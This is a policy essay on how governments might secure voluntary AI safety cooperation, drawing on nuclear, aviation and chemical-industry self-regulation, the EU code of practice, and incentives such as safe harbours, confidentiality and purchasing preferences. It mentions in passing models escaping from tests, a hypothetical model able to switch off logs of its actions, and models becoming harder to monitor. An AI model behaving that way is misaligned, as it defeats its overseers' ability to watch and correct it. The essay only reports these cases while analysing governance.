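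The agreement depends on who has more bargaining power. A regulator that can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer can demand measures costing almost $30 million. If the firm can make such an offer instead, it will propose just enough to make the regulator prefer the agreement to waiting for the law. Either way, the agreement becomes weaker as the law becomes less likely to pass. If the chance of passing falls to 5%, the firm will refuse anything that costs more than $5 million.

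### One company and six companies

Frontier AI has several developers, and a new rule would probably apply to all of them, whether or not they had cooperated. A simple model shows why this matters. It is only illustrative, and its numbers are invented. A company joins a voluntary scheme if:

*c* − *b* < (*p* − *q*)*R*

Here *c* is the company's cost of joining and *b* is its private benefit, such as learning about flaws in its model. *R* is what the rule would cost the company, *p* is the probability of the rule without cooperation, and *q* is the probability with it. The left side is the net cost of joining, and the right side is the expected regulatory cost that cooperation avoids.

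Suppose that, in millions of dollars, *c* = 10, *b* = 4 and *R* = 100, and that cooperation cuts the probability of the rule from 0.3 to 0.1. Joining has a net cost of 6 and avoids an expected cost of 20. A company should therefore join if its decision determines whether the probability falls.

Now suppose there are six such companies, and each supplies a sixth of the effect. One of them, Alder, would still pay 6 to join, but joining would save it only 20 ÷ 6, or about 3.3, so it stays out. The other five reason in the same way and nobody joins, even though each company would be 14 better off if all six did. This is free-riding, in which a company benefits from others' cooperation without bearing the cost. The scheme would fail even if full cooperation ruled out regulation completely, because joining would then save Alder only 5, which is still less than the 6 it would pay.

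| Alder's situation | Net cost of joining | Expected cost avoided | Does joining pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its decision settles the outcome | 6 | 20 | Yes |
| It supplies a sixth of the effect | 6 | 3.3 | No |
| It supplies a sixth, but *b* rises to 7 | 3 | 3.3 | Yes, barely |
| The threat recedes only if all six join | 6 | 20 | Yes, if the other five join |

The third row shows the value of a selective benefit, which only participants receive. If the other companies' cooperation prevents regulation, Alder avoids it whether or not it joins, but it gets the government's help with its own safeguards only if it joins. In this example, a benefit worth slightly more than 6.7 is enough to change its decision.

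The fourth row shows a way to do without the extra benefit. If officials promise to hold off on imposing the rule only when all six companies join, any one company's refusal would bring back the threat for everyone. But officials would then have to impose the rule on five cooperative companies because of one holdout, and the companies may doubt that officials would do it.

### When some companies join and others don't

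Free-riding doesn't always stop a scheme from working. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) gives an example with two identical factories. Each emits 10 units of pollution and earns $100. The regulator wants total emissions to fall from 20 units to 16, and will tax both factories at $4 a unit if they miss the target. If only one factory participates, it has to cut all 4 units itself.

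| Profits (factory A, factory B) | B participates | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| A participates | $96, $96 | $84, $100 |
| A stays out | $100, $84 | $64, $64 |

If B stays out, A earns $84 by participating and $64 if it lets the tax take effect, so A makes the whole cut. The factories meet the target even though B does nothing and keeps its $100. They would earn more in total if they shared the work, but either could then gain $4 by dropping out.

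A stricter target makes this outcome less secure. If the regulator wants emissions of 12 units, a factory that makes all the cuts itself earns $36, the same as it would under the tax. It has no reason to prefer participating, so the scheme may collapse.

A voluntary scheme can reduce total pollution even if some factories stay out, because extra cuts at one factory can offset another's emissions. But a careful AI developer can't make a rival's model safer by testing its own more thoroughly. If the least careful developer creates most of the danger, a scheme that every other developer joins may leave most of it in place.

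The participation model also assumes that cooperation makes regulation less likely. Cooperation could instead make it more likely by showing legislators that a precaution is practical, as the Seoul pledges may have done in California. In that case *q* would be higher than *p*, and a company that feared regulation would have a reason to stay out. A large developer might even want a rule if its smaller rivals could not afford to comply.

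### Nuclear power: inspection by peers

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year to inspect one another's plants. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), every company running or building a commercial nuclear plant in the country had been a member from the start.

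An INPO team visits each plant about every two years. Full reviews involve about 18 to 25 experts, including people from other operators. They watch the control-room crew handle simulated emergencies and compare the plant with standards that are often stricter than federal rules. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (substantially reduced safety margin). It gives the results to the company's chief executive in person but doesn't publish them.

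This takes a lot of money and expert time. The *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission published with INPO in May 2026, puts INPO's annual budget at about $110 million, mostly from members' dues. INPO has about 375 staff, including people on loan from the industry for up to two years, and expected to borrow another 650 people for short assignments in 2025. Operators must also share reports of accidents and equipment failures. When INPO considers a problem serious enough, its recommendations are mandatory for every member.

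In the early 1980s the industry's typical plant produced 63% of its maximum possible output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most plants had no such shutdowns. Workers' total radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels.

These are INPO's own figures, and it is hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused, because every operator joined and there are no non-members to compare them with. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), by the industry's lobby group, NEI, credits several causes, including a strong independent regulator. Peer inspection also failed to prevent a serious lapse at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that corrosion had eaten deep into the reactor's lid. Still,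 the improvement was large and lasted for decades, and INPO's methods were demanding enough to have plausibly contributed to it.

### What gave INPO its power

INPO can warn a company's chief executive, then its board, and finally suspend its membership. As of 2007, it had never needed to suspend a member. Members took the possibility of suspension seriously, partly because of an indirect legal requirement.

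The NRC requires operators to carry at least $1.06 billion of property insurance for each reactor site to pay for cleanup after an accident. Nearly all of that insurance comes from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer owned by its customers, according to *A.M. Best Affirms NEIL's Financial Strength and Issuer Credit Ratings* (2020). NEIL sells policies only to INPO members (Trout, 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*), and INPO's findings affect their premiums. No law requires an operator to join INPO, but one that left could have great trouble insuring its plant and therefore running it legally.

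The regulator could also act on what INPO found. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO twice gave its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The paper quotes the political scientist Joseph Rees, who called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

The operators also shared a reputation. After Three Mile Island, opposition to nuclear power affected all of them, so each had a reason to care how the others ran their plants. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer and damaging details began to emerge, other operators pressed the two to settle. Most also had little to lose by helping one another, because they supplied electricity in different regions and rarely competed for customers.

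Shared costs alone had not been enough to make operators supervise themselves effectively. Since 1975 the law had required them to help pay for a very large accident at any member's plant, but only after it happened. Trout points out that they didn't create an effective supervisory body until a real accident had happened and they were paying premiums in advance.

### Aviation: reporting mistakes without punishment

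Most air accidents follow mistakes that other crews have made without crashing. Those crews know what went wrong, but they may keep quiet if they could lose their licence for reporting it. In 1951 the safety engineer Jerome Lederer proposed a place where staff could "confess without being ridiculed or punished", according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*.

The United States created a confidential reporting scheme for aviation safety in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, which cannot discipline them and removes their names before sharing the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), although this doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The protection is a selective benefit because pilots who don't report don't get it.

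Airlines run similar programmes of their own. US regulations require commercial airlines to have a safety management system (Prinzel et al., 2024), and the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) lists non-punitive reporting among the system's required parts. Airlines must therefore provide a reporting channel, but employees choose whether to use it.

Airlines also pool their data, under strict limits that keep them willing to contribute. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, even federal accident investigators needed a special agreement, signed in 2012, to see summaries of the shared data, and they have to request access case by case.

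In the late 1990s the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to act on such information. Its members study what causes accidents, choose the most promising remedies and agree to adopt them. They aimed to reduce the risk of fatal accidents in US commercial aviation by 80% in ten years, and it fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. New aircraft and regulations also contributed. Gizmodo's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* puts the current risk of dying on a commercial flight at less than 1 in 98 million and suggests a similar team for AI.

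Such a team would lack much of what supports the aviation one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) attributes aviation's record to many measures working together, including advance approval of new designs, flight tests, compulsory accident reports, government research and occasional criminal charges. The system did worse when the regulator relied too heavily on Boeing. Two of the company's 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and in 2020 Congress limited manufacturers' power to certify their own safety-critical systems.

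Collecting reports also achieves little unless someone acts on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found that data collected before the crash showed thousands of close encounters between planes and helicopters around the airport.

The AI industry could copy parts of aviation's approach to safety without a full licensing system. *Beyond Training* (2026) highlights a proposal by the legal scholar Michael Chatzipanagiotis to separate incident reports from liability and create independent investigators, as aviation does. AI developers have already disclosed models escaping from tests, and the industry could learn from these near-accidents. A reporting channel for individual engineers would be closest to aviation's system, because pilots can report mistakes without first consulting their airline's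 lawyers.

The comparison with aviation works less well for testing. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that AI's abilities change quickly and that people disagree more about what to measure in AI than about whether an aircraft is airworthy. Aviation also became safe by learning from crashes, an approach poorly suited to AI accidents that would be too large to recover from.

### Chemicals: a promise without checks

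The chemical industry had a similar reputation problem. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and polls found that most Americans didn't distinguish between chemical companies. The share with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade group, adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

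Nash, who studied codes like this, found that trade associations imposed them only in industries that the public distrusted or thought unsafe. A code can put companies off joining an association, since they can get many of its benefits, such as its lobbying, without being members.

Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices, covering subjects such as pollution, emergencies and transport. The codes required certain kinds of programme but not particular results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could choose the amount. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. Nobody outside the company had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

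King and Lenox used companies' reports of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 to test whether the programme worked. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was and compared each factory with others of similar size in the same part of the industry. The study covered 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

Companies that polluted more than similar firms were more likely to be members, possibly because they had more to learn or because membership made them look as responsible as everyone else. After joining, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. But members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while other companies began improving faster.

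The evidence that the programme made members worse is weak. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, though that test had little statistical power because few companies joined or left during the period. The gap could also have arisen because members reported their emissions more honestly or made the easy improvements earlier. The evidence better supports King and Lenox's conclusion that Responsible Care did not make its members improve faster than non-members.

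They suggest that the programme acted as a "smoke screen" because careless companies could show the same membership as careful ones. Outsiders then had more trouble telling them apart, which reduced the pressure on careless companies to improve. By 2002 the industry had tightened its rules, replacing the codes with a new management system and adding a compulsory security programme that outsiders verify, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox directly helped to improve the programme.

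AI companies' public pledges resemble the early version of Responsible Care because the companies promise to have certain processes and mostly report on themselves. Wang and colleagues found public evidence for only about half of what the companies promised in 2023. The September 2026 accord adds external auditors, but each company chooses its own.

### What AI has and what it lacks

| What stood behind the scheme | Nuclear power | Aviation | Chemicals, 1990s | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
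|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Can shut a plant | Can ground an aircraft or airline | Enforced pollution law, but not the programme | No US agency with a general power to stop a release |
| Insurer | Required membership and used the findings | No central part | No central part | Covers smaller accidents; no link to testing |
| Shared reputation | Very strong | Strong | Strong | Real, but rivals may gain from an accident |
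| Outside checks | Frequent peer inspections | Regulator and accident investigators | None required at first | Government tests by consent; company-hired auditors |

A shared reputation was not enough by itself to make companies improve. The chemical companies had as strong a reason as the nuclear operators to protect their industry's name, but they could do so by looking better instead of polluting less. The nuclear operators had inspectors who could tell real improvement from the appearance of it, and a regulator and an insurer who could act on what the inspectors found.

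Trout, who works for a company that sells AI insurance, argues that AI developers also depend on one another's reputations, because one careless developer could cause a disaster that turns the public against them all. This seems right for a very large accident, but less so for a moderate one. A customer who lost confidence in ChatGPT after a data leak could easily switch to Claude, so Anthropic might gain from OpenAI's failure. A nuclear operator in Ohio could not win customers in this way when a plant in Pennsylvania failed.

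Insurers have begun to cover small and medium-sized AI product failures, but not yet the AI catastrophes that would be most like Three Mile Island. Trout thinks the market won't create an AI version of NEIL, the nuclear industry's mutual insurer, by itself. He proposes that the law require the largest developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual. He thinks the Frontier Model Forum could be the start of an AI version of INPO, but with "a very long way to go". The Forum currently lets members exchange warnings, but it doesn't send their engineers to inspect and grade one another's safeguards, as INPO does at nuclear plants.

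Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) are more hopeful in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, an Oxford study that draws on aviation and nuclear power to make recommendations to industry groups and national regulators. They argue that voluntary safety work can make good use of AI companies' expertise without burdening them excessively. But they chose two industries in which such groups had been "key to improving safety outcomes", so their cases can show how a successful scheme works but not how often voluntary schemes succeed. Responsible Care is a counterexample. It had wide membership, detailed codes and a frightened industry, yet its members did no better than the companies outside it.

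After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the White House commission investigating it considered recommending a body for offshore drilling modeled on the nuclear industry's INPO. The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said that any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Policymakers in Washington have mostly tried to do without such regulation for AI.

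### How strong is the threat in 2026?

Opponents in the Senate have blocked a bill that would have made government reviews of frontier models mandatory. President Trump also opposes binding rules. A company deciding whether to cooperate in late 2026 could reasonably conclude that a federal testing law is unlikely to pass soon.

In the participation model, that makes *p* small. If the chance of a rule is 5% instead of 30%, even a company whose decision alone would remove the risk completely saves only 5 by joining. The net cost of joining is still 6, so the threat no longer gives that company enough reason to join.

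But five companies let CAISI test their models and six signed the September accord, so something other than fear of a testing law must have persuaded them. Testing gives a company free expert help in finding flaws, and signing the accord pleased a White House that can hurt a company in other ways. The accord also puts little burden on companies, at least until they have to build the controls it describes. When *b* is larger than *c*, a company joins without any threat. This would explain why many companies make promises that burden them little, while none has agreed to let the government delay a release. The argument is only suggestive, because nobody outside the companies knows how they weigh these benefits and burdens.

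The chance that a law will pass can also change quickly. The nuclear industry accepted peer inspections within a year of Three Mile Island, and Congress limited aircraft manufacturers' self-certification soon after the 737 MAX crashes. After an AI accident, legislators who wanted mandatory reviews could revive the blocked bill. A developer that plans ten years ahead should therefore take the threat of legislation more seriously than this year's votes suggest.

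Such a law could also be expensive. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed fining developers at least $1 million a day for deploying an advanced AI system without complying with an Energy Department evaluation programme. In the model, *R* may therefore be high while *p* is low. The expected cost is *R* times *p*, but executives under pressure to launch may give little thought to a large cost that seems remote.

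State laws are a more immediate pressure. California's law on safety frameworks also requires large developers to report serious incidents, and New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025. These laws make further state rules a credible threat, possibly the strongest background threat American developers now face. They also make some voluntary commitments easier to meet, since a company that has already written a framework for California can use much of it to keep a federal pledge.

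But a company has to obey California's law whether or not it lets CAISI test its models. The law therefore gives it little reason to join a federal scheme unless joining would make the next state law less likely, and an agreement with the federal government doesn't bind California's legislature.

State laws also change what companies want from Congress. A developer facing different requirements in several states might prefer one federal law that overrides them, even if it includes mandatory tests. Blocking such a bill would spare the developer those tests but leave it subject to the differing state laws.

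## Incentives governments can offer

A government can offer AI developers a federal law that overrides state rules in return for cooperation. It can also treat faults that companies report themselves leniently, keep their submissions confidential, simplify legal compliance, buy from companies that cooperate, or lend them its experts. In the participation model, each of these incentives raises *b*, the private benefit of joining, provided that only companies that join receive the incentive.

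Benefits also give a government some influence after a company has joined, because the government can withdraw them. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined seven US schemes that enforce security standards in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Their study for the research organisation RAND, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, found that voluntary schemes commonly rely on the threat of withdrawing benefits. For example, a cloud company that neglects its security can lose its FedRAMP authorisation, and with it all its federal customers. The threat works only if the benefit is worth more to the company than avoiding the rules.

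### Safe harbours for companies that report faults

A safe harbour for AI faults would protect a developer from penalties if it found a fault, reported it promptly and fixed it. Without that protection, a developer has a reason not to look for faults, because looking creates records that regulators and injured customers can use against it.

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency has offered to reduce fines for companies that report their own violations. Under its current policy, a company that discovers a violation through regular audits, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, normally within 60 days, can avoid the punitive part of the fine. The agency can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rule. The policy excludes repeat violations, violations that caused serious harm, and those an inspector had already found.

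Suppose Alder discovers on 3 March that its model can switch off the logs of its actions. The same timetable would give Alder until 24 March to tell CAISI and until 2 May to fix the fault. That is too slow for a fault that hackers could exploit. OpenAI repaired the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, so an AI version could reasonably set much shorter deadlines.

Only companies that report faults would get this protection. The public would lose some revenue from fines and perhaps some deterrence, and if the protection also blocked private lawsuits, injured people would have to bear their own losses. A company could game the scheme by reporting trivial faults to look candid while hiding a serious one. It could also avoid investigating a suspicious test result so that it never officially discovers a fault. Employees are the most likely to notice either trick. CSET,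 a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, proposes giving them a secure line to tell the government when a company's actions don't match its commitments, with legal protection and possibly payment for those who use it.

The US government's main difficulty is that it has few penalties to waive. No federal law requires testing, so there are no federal penalties for failing to test, and CAISI can't waive a fine under California's law. Congress would have to create some duties before it could offer much relief from them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report led by an AI insurer, suggests compulsory disclosure of severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymised database at NIST, modelled on aviation's confidential reporting scheme. That division makes sense because companies have the strongest reasons to hide severe incidents.

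Outside researchers need protection too, because a company can suspend the account of someone who probes its model for faults, or threaten to sue. CSET wants a safe harbour against both. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends one for auditors and safety researchers who act in good faith and follow established practice, designed to keep everyone responsible for any real harm they cause. A safe harbour costs the public very little, and companies could offer it now in their terms of service.

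### Confidentiality

A company is more likely to hand over test results or an account of a break-in if it trusts the government to keep them secret. US law already protects some material in this way. Since 2002, owners of critical infrastructure have been able to submit protected information about their weak points to the federal government. The public can't obtain this information through freedom of information requests, and plaintiffs generally can't use it in a civil lawsuit without the owner's consent. The 2015 cybersecurity act gives similar protection to warnings about attacks, along with its antitrust exemption.

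Only companies that submit information benefit from these protections. A company could abuse them by submitting an embarrassing document to suppress it. The 2002 law prevents this by letting officials and plaintiffs use the same information if they get it independently. Any similar protections for AI companies would need the same limit.

Secrecy leaves the public less informed, and it benefits governments as well as companies. When officials refused to release the framework for early access to models, one ground they cited was the law that protects information-sharing about cybersecurity. That protection was meant to reassure companies, but it also helped the government keep its own rules secret.

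CSET suggests that a body such as CAISI could receive sensitive reports and pass them to an agency that can act on them. But CSET also sees strong reasons to publish even fairly sensitive information about what models can do, partly because too much secrecy could cause mistrust between countries. For audits, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving the full report to the board, executives and sometimes regulators, and a summary or redacted version to everyone else. A government could promise to treat companies' submissions the same way, and to release technical details once a fault no longer exists.

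### The EU code of practice

The European Union gives cooperative companies an easier way to show that they obey the law. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and have a copyright policy. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Independent experts turned these duties into a code of practice with separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission published the code in July 2025.

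The code is a voluntary way to meet duties that the Act makes compulsory. A company can refuse to sign the code or withdraw from it at any time, but those duties still apply. Companies that sign get several advantages, most of them listed in the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

| | Company that signs | Company that doesn't sign |
|---|---|---|
| Showing compliance | Can rely on the code | Must report its own measures and explain why they are enough |
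| Supervision | The Commission mainly checks that it follows the code | The Commission may ask for more information and more access to models |
| Measures not in place soon after signing | The Commission assumes good faith and helps | No equivalent promise |
| Fines | The Commission may give credit for its commitments | No such credit |

PYMNTS, a business news site, reported that the credit on fines comes from the Commission's guidelines. Signing may make it easier for a company to show that it complies with the Act, but under the same guidelines it does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

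By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Nvidia and the leading Chinese developers are not on the list.

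The list of companies that signed the White House accord is quite different. Microsoft and Amazon signed the code but not the accord. Meta's chief executive drafted the accord, although his company had rejected the code. The lists may differ because the accord pleased a president and had no deadlines at first, while the code reduced the work of complying with a law that companies had to obey anyway. That benefit didn't persuade Meta, even though the law carries large fines.

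The code still influences Meta, which refused to sign it. The Commission suggests that non-signatories compare their own measures with the code's and explain the gaps, so Meta may have to justify its measures by reference to the code. Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* reports that lawyers at William Fry questioned how voluntary the code is. The Commission responds that it needs to ask non-signatories for more information because it knows less about how they comply. That is fair as long as it asks for the kind of information that signatories have already given. If it repeatedly asked Meta for information it didn't need, it would be punishing Meta for refusing to sign.

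The code's safety chapter has the same weakness as the Seoul pledge, because each signatory writes its own framework and could set lenient limits. However, a company can't opt out of a chapter and keep all the advantages of signing, because the Commission withholds them for the duties that chapter covers.

### Enforcement of the AI Act since August 2026

The Commission couldn't enforce the duties during the first year they applied. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and restrict their sale (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to PPC Land, a marketing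 news site.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, but the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not say which companies had received them. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected developers to have signed the code or to be complying in another way. Mätzler describes the supervision before August as very cooperative.

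Signing has not exempted companies from scrutiny. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. It does not appear to have fined any developer yet, so nobody knows how much credit it would give a signatory.

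The cost to the public is mostly for staff, and the EU has assigned few people to the work. Its unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the new powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups and others complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and urge the EU to build the capacity to check those claims. Without that capacity, making it easier to show compliance could also make it easier for developers to claim compliance without complying.

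### Overriding state laws

The most valuable incentive for developers in the United States would be relief from differing state laws. A president can't grant this by executive order, because overriding a state law generally takes an act of Congress. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a proposal for federal legislation. Congress had shown little enthusiasm for such legislation. In July 2025, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill.

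OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a more balanced bargain. OpenAI wants Congress to build on the laws of California, New York and Illinois by requiring yearly independent audits, incident reports and whistleblower protections. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release. Once in place, this framework would override state laws on the same frontier risks, but states could still legislate on matters like child safety and electricity.

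The order of these steps matters because if the override came first, the public would lose California's protections and get only a promise in return. Even in OpenAI's order, the details favour developers. CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. A developer could make an understaffed CAISI miss the deadline by submitting several models at once or by answering its questions slowly. Congress could remove the advantage of slow answers by pausing the deadline whenever CAISI was waiting for the company.

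An override of this kind would apply to every developer, including the least cooperative, so it is better understood as a bargain between Congress and the whole industry than as a selective benefit. Congress could make it selective by limiting it to companies that accept federal supervision, much as it has done for banks. A US bank can choose a federal charter, which frees it from some state laws but puts it under a federal supervisor.

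That arrangement shows the risk of overriding state law when the federal supervisor is weak. In 2004 the supervisor declared that many state lending laws, including rules against abusive mortgages, did not apply to the banks it supervised. This left borrowers with less protection than the states wanted, and banks could choose the supervisor they preferred. Congress narrowed the override in 2010, after the financial crisis.

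California's AI act offers a gentler alternative by letting state officials recognise a federal law, regulation or guidance document on reporting safety incidents if it is at least as strict as the state's own rule. A developer that follows the recognised document then meets the state's requirement. Companies have only one set of reports to write, and the state can still reverse its decision. This could also make voluntary federal guidance more valuable, because following it would count towards a legal duty.

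The November 2026 midterm elections may have made a bargain more likely. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that Democrats won both houses of Congress, partly because of voters' worries about AI and data centres. A Congress that wants binding rules could trade with a president who wants fewer state laws, although Trump could still veto the resulting bill.

### Preference in public purchasing

A government can use its purchasing to reward companies that cooperate. It can give them extra credit when it compares bids, or buy only from companies it has authorised. OpenAI proposes the stricter version for frontier systems, which would bar federal agencies from using any that have not gone through a recognised safety evaluation. The evaluation would cover the system as agencies use it, including its safeguards.

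Only companies that take part can benefit, and officials can start offering this incentive without a new law. The incentive is stronger the more a company wants government business, and the one-dollar deals of 2025 suggest that several developers wanted it strongly. The public faces higher prices or less choice, and small firms may drop out. Mitch and colleagues found that many businesses, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, regard the security rules for defence contractors as a serious barrier.

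Governments buying AI can easily end up rewarding good paperwork. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines a questionnaire that a coalition of US state and local governments gives to companies selling AI. More than 300 public bodies use it, and its 23 open-ended questions cover topics such as data, testing and intended use. The paper draws on interviews with 19 buyers and sellers and an analysis of 39 completed questionnaires. Governments wanted the questionnaires to help them assess risk, but sellers often treated them as advertising or a harmless formality, and the answers often lacked the detail officials needed. The coalition mainly checks whether the answers are complete, not whether they are true.

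Kuehnert and colleagues still found the questionnaires useful for starting a conversation between buyer and seller, but they recommend combining them with tests or outside assessments. The US defence department came to a similar conclusion about cybersecurity. For years it let contractors vouch for their own compliance, but it has since begun to require many of them to get independent assessments.

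It is also harder to stop a company from submitting a carefully protected version of its model to the government and selling a less protected one to everyone else. Buyers could address this by assessing the company as well as the product, as *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends. The paper also suggests that contracts require frontier developers to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. An insurer with its own money at stake might check the safeguards more carefully than a purchasing officer would.

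Purchasing is also the incentive governments can most easily turn into a punishment, as Anthropic found. Companies will trust a purchasing preference only if officials apply published criteria and give reasons for rejections.

### Help in kind

Governments can easily give companies some kinds of help that the companies could not buy. Intelligence agencies know which foreign groups are trying to steal models. National laboratories have classified data for testing whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. CSET recommends that agencies share both. It also recommends that officials with long experience of running secure facilities share their methods, even when the intelligence behind those methods has to stay secret. It warns that protecting model weights from a hostile government while millions of people use the model could take years.

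RAND researchers also suggest that government hackers could test a company's defences and that government vetting programmes could help it screen staff for sensitive jobs. Both would help companies protect model weights, which appears to be the commitment they have kept worst since 2023.

A government can reserve most of this help for companies that cooperate, though anyone can read published guidance. The main drawback for the public is that the help occupies scarce specialists, who could be protecting a power grid instead of a company worth a trillion dollars or more. A company can also accept the help without acting on it, or use the government's visits to advertise its safety. An agency can limit this by returning only if the company has fixed the problems found on the last visit.

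The Energy Department's Genesis Mission is the largest recent example of the government offering laboratories and computing. President Trump launched it in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI, using the national laboratories' supercomputers and data. The next month the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI.

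The Mission shows that developers want to work with the laboratories, but it isn't a reward for safety work. The department presented it as a programme for scientific discovery, and many of the companies were suppliers of models, chips or cloud services as much as beneficiaries. The Mission could become an incentive if the department gave access to its most valuable data only to companies that protect their model weights well and let CAISI test their models. That condition would be easy to justify, because the data would need protection too.

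Computing power is a weaker incentive because the largest developers probably have more of it than any agency could lend them. Free computing would be more useful to universities, small developers and independent testers. CAISI itself has too little computing power, and OpenAI has proposed giving it access to classified computers for its tests.

### RAND's four models

Mitch and colleagues combine several of these incentives into four models for improving AI developers' security. These four address the theft, misuse and sabotage of AI models, so they don't cover everything that a safety test would.

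| Model | What it asks of government | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new law, a new institute in the Commerce Department, inspectors and penetration testers | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | New purchasing rules and a branch of FedRAMP for AI | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by industry | Little, since a consortium sets and enforces the standards | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
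| Self-regulation with government help | Work on standards, intelligence, security tests and staff vetting | Low | Low | Low |

Under the first model, the government could fine a developer or suspend its operations. Under the second, it could withdraw the developer's authorisation. Under the third, the consortium could withdraw the developer's certificate and publish the reason. The fourth model, which is closest to what the United States has now, has no formal penalty.

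The ratings are the researchers' judgements, based on their case studies and expert interviews. They seem broadly right, but the third may be too generous. Certification by industry would resemble the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme unless someone outside the consortium cared about the certificate, as the insurer and the regulator did in nuclear power. A government could cheaply provide some of that outside support by recognising the certificate in its purchasing, as Trout and colleagues suggest for private standards that prove effective.

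The second model looks like the best choice for a government that wants cooperation to stay voluntary. It needs no new law, and its penalty follows naturally from its benefit. But a developer that doesn't sell to the government can ignore it. RAND's researchers advise choosing according to how dangerous the AI models are. If a stolen AI model could cause a catastrophe, leaving out even one developer might be unacceptable, and only the first model would cover them all.

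### Immunity from lawsuits in return for certification

The most powerful incentive would be to protect certified companies from lawsuits. In 2025 a California bill, SB 813, proposed private bodies that would certify AI models. As introduced, it would have given developers of certified models a defence against claims for injury and property damage. The bill did not become law that year.

Immunity from liability would probably attract companies that other incentives don't. A developer can't easily predict how a jury will rule on a new technology, and a single disaster could bankrupt the company. It might accept regular inspections and expensive safeguards to remove that uncertainty. Only certified companies would receive immunity, so others couldn't free-ride.

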